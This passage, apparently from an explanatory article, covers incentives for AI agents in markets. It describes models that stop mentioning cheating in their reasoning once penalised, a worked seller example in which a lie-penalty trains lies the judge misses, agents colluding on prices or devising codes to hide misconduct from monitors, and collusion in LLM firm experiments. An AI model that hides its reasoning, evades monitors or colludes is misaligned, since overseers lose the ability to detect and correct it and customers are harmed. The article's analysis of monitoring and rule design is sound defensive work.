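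In a comparable Google run, the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, and the model mentioned cheating at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra cheating, since models can also learn to cheat more in ordinary training. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this case as an example of why.

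The same thing can happen to a negotiator. Suppose a seller can sell rice for $1.40 honestly or for $1.60 by inventing a rival buyer, and a judge model deducts 0.50 for every lie it catches. The judge catches 60% of crude lies and 20% of subtle ones.

| What the seller does | Gain from the sale | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Lies crudely | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
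| Lies subtly | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Before the penalty, both lies earned 0.60. With the penalty, the crude lie is the worst option and the subtle lie is the best, so training pushes the seller towards lies that the judge usually misses. A penalty above 1.00 would make honesty the best option. But if the judge also wrongly accuses honest sellers 10% of the time, the penalty must exceed 2.00, and honest sellers then lose half their gain to false accusations.

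Penalising lies still makes more sense than penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its private reasoning. A lie to a buyer does harm when the buyer reads it, so fewer lies means fewer misled buyers, even if some of the lies become subtler. Private reasoning about cheating does no harm in itself and helps the developer notice the cheating. Messages about price-fixing fall between the two. Sellers may need messages to agree on a price floor, but Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices without private messages, so penalising talk of price-fixing could remove the evidence and leave prices high.

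Groups could make this worse. Anderson expects that agents might cooperate to hide misconduct from a judge, for example by developing a code. Anderson also warns that this pressure can arise by accident, even if the developer never penalises agents for what a monitor sees.

A safer penalty depends on facts that the agent can't disguise, such as its actual price limit or its costs. But to catch an agent that invents a rival buyer, the program checking these facts would also need to know which buyers exist. Removing whatever rewarded the misconduct, as Anthropic tried to do for Opus 4.8, avoids teaching the model to hide the misconduct but can remove useful skills.

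### Changing the rules instead of the agents

All these methods change what the agent learns to pursue. A developer can instead keep rewarding the agent only for its own gain and change the game so that cooperating is the most profitable choice. Economists have long studied four ways to do this, and the prisoner's dilemma shows what each requires.

Two agents could sign a binding contract under which an agent that defects on a cooperator pays the cooperator 3. The defector is then left with 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and the cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Any payment above 2 would make defecting on a cooperator worse than cooperating. A selfish agent has good reason to sign, since without the contract both would defect and get 1.

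A mediator is a program that plays for any agent that hands over its move, and it requires no payments between agents. It cooperates if both agents hand over their moves and defects if only one does. An agent that hands over its move gets 3 if its partner does the same, while an agent that plays for itself against the mediator gets at most 1. If the partner plays for itself, handing over the move is never worse than defecting.

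Sanctions are fines from an outside authority. If the authority catches a defector with probability p, the fine F must satisfy p × F > 2 to deter defection. An authority that catches one defection in five needs a fine above 10.

Reputation works through later partners. Suppose a fraction c of partners check an agent's record and defect if it is bad, while the rest cooperate regardless. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 a round. One that always defects gets 5 in the first round and then 5 − 4c on average. If δ is the weight on the next round, honesty is the better policy when

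c × δ > 1/2

Even a very patient agent will cheat unless more than half of its partners check.

| Rule | Condition for cooperation | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Payment above 2 | Who defected |
| Mediator | Both hand over their moves | Who has handed over a move |
| Sanction | p × F above 2 | Who defected, at least some of the time |
| Reputation | c × δ above 1/2 | What the agent did to earlier partners |

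*Institutional AI* tested sanctions on language-model agents acting as firms, which could collude by holding back supply. The agents had no special rules in one condition and a written ban on collusion in their prompts in another. In a third, a separate program watched for signs of coordination and imposed penalties that it had announced in advance. Each condition had 90 runs, with six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without special rules and in 5.6% of those with penalties. The written ban made no reliable difference.

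That is a large effect, and it fits Paliskara and colleagues' finding that agents handled group orders much better when the software blocked checkout while messages were unread. Both rules worked without further training of the models, which is a strong argument for changing the rules. A marketplace can enforce rules on agents that other companies built, and it can correct a bad rule without retraining any models.

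But the result is also limited because the agents had no chance to learn from the penalties. If a company keeps training its agent on profit after fines, the fines become part of the reward, and the agent may learn to avoid detection, just as the seller in the example learned to lie subtly. A better test would train agents under the rule for a long time and measure prices directly instead of relying on the program that imposes the penalties.

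Detecting collusion also requires looking at several agents together, since each seller's price can look ordinary on its own. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that read one agent's record at a time missed harmful tasks split among several agents. If the monitor is a language model, Anderson recommends using a different model from the one the agents use, ideally from another family, so that the same influence is less likely to affect both.

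Fines have to be large to deter collusion if detection is rare. In Fish and colleagues' pricing market, each seller earns 11.5 more per round at the monopoly price than under competition. If an authority catches collusion in 5% of rounds, the fine has to exceed 230, about ten rounds of competitive profit.

Rules that help agents cooperate can also help them form a cartel. GPT-5.6 Sol could gain $10.16 on the day it undercut the agreed price of drinks. A binding contract with an $11 penalty would have kept it to the agreement, even on the last day of trading. DRIVE would have the same effect in training, because it would transfer reward from the seller that cut its price to those that didn't. Whoever enforces the contracts has to refuse those that harm customers, because customers aren't parties to the contracts and their losses aren't counted in the sellers' rewards.

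Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings, which differ in who can enforce rules on the agents. When one organisation runs every agent, it can use any method described here, from retraining the agents to blocking their actions. When several organisations share a platform, the operator can enforce common rules, but no single organisation controls the whole system. The open internet has no central authority, so control depends on public infrastructure and collective action.

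Reputation works without anyone in charge, which might make it seem the best fit for that last setting, but it requires agents to have lasting identities. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the remaining gaps. Without them, an agent with a bad record can come back under a new name. Partners could protect themselves by asking each newcomer for a deposit larger than what the newcomer could gain by cheating once, but then somebody trustworthy has to hold the deposits and decide who cheated.
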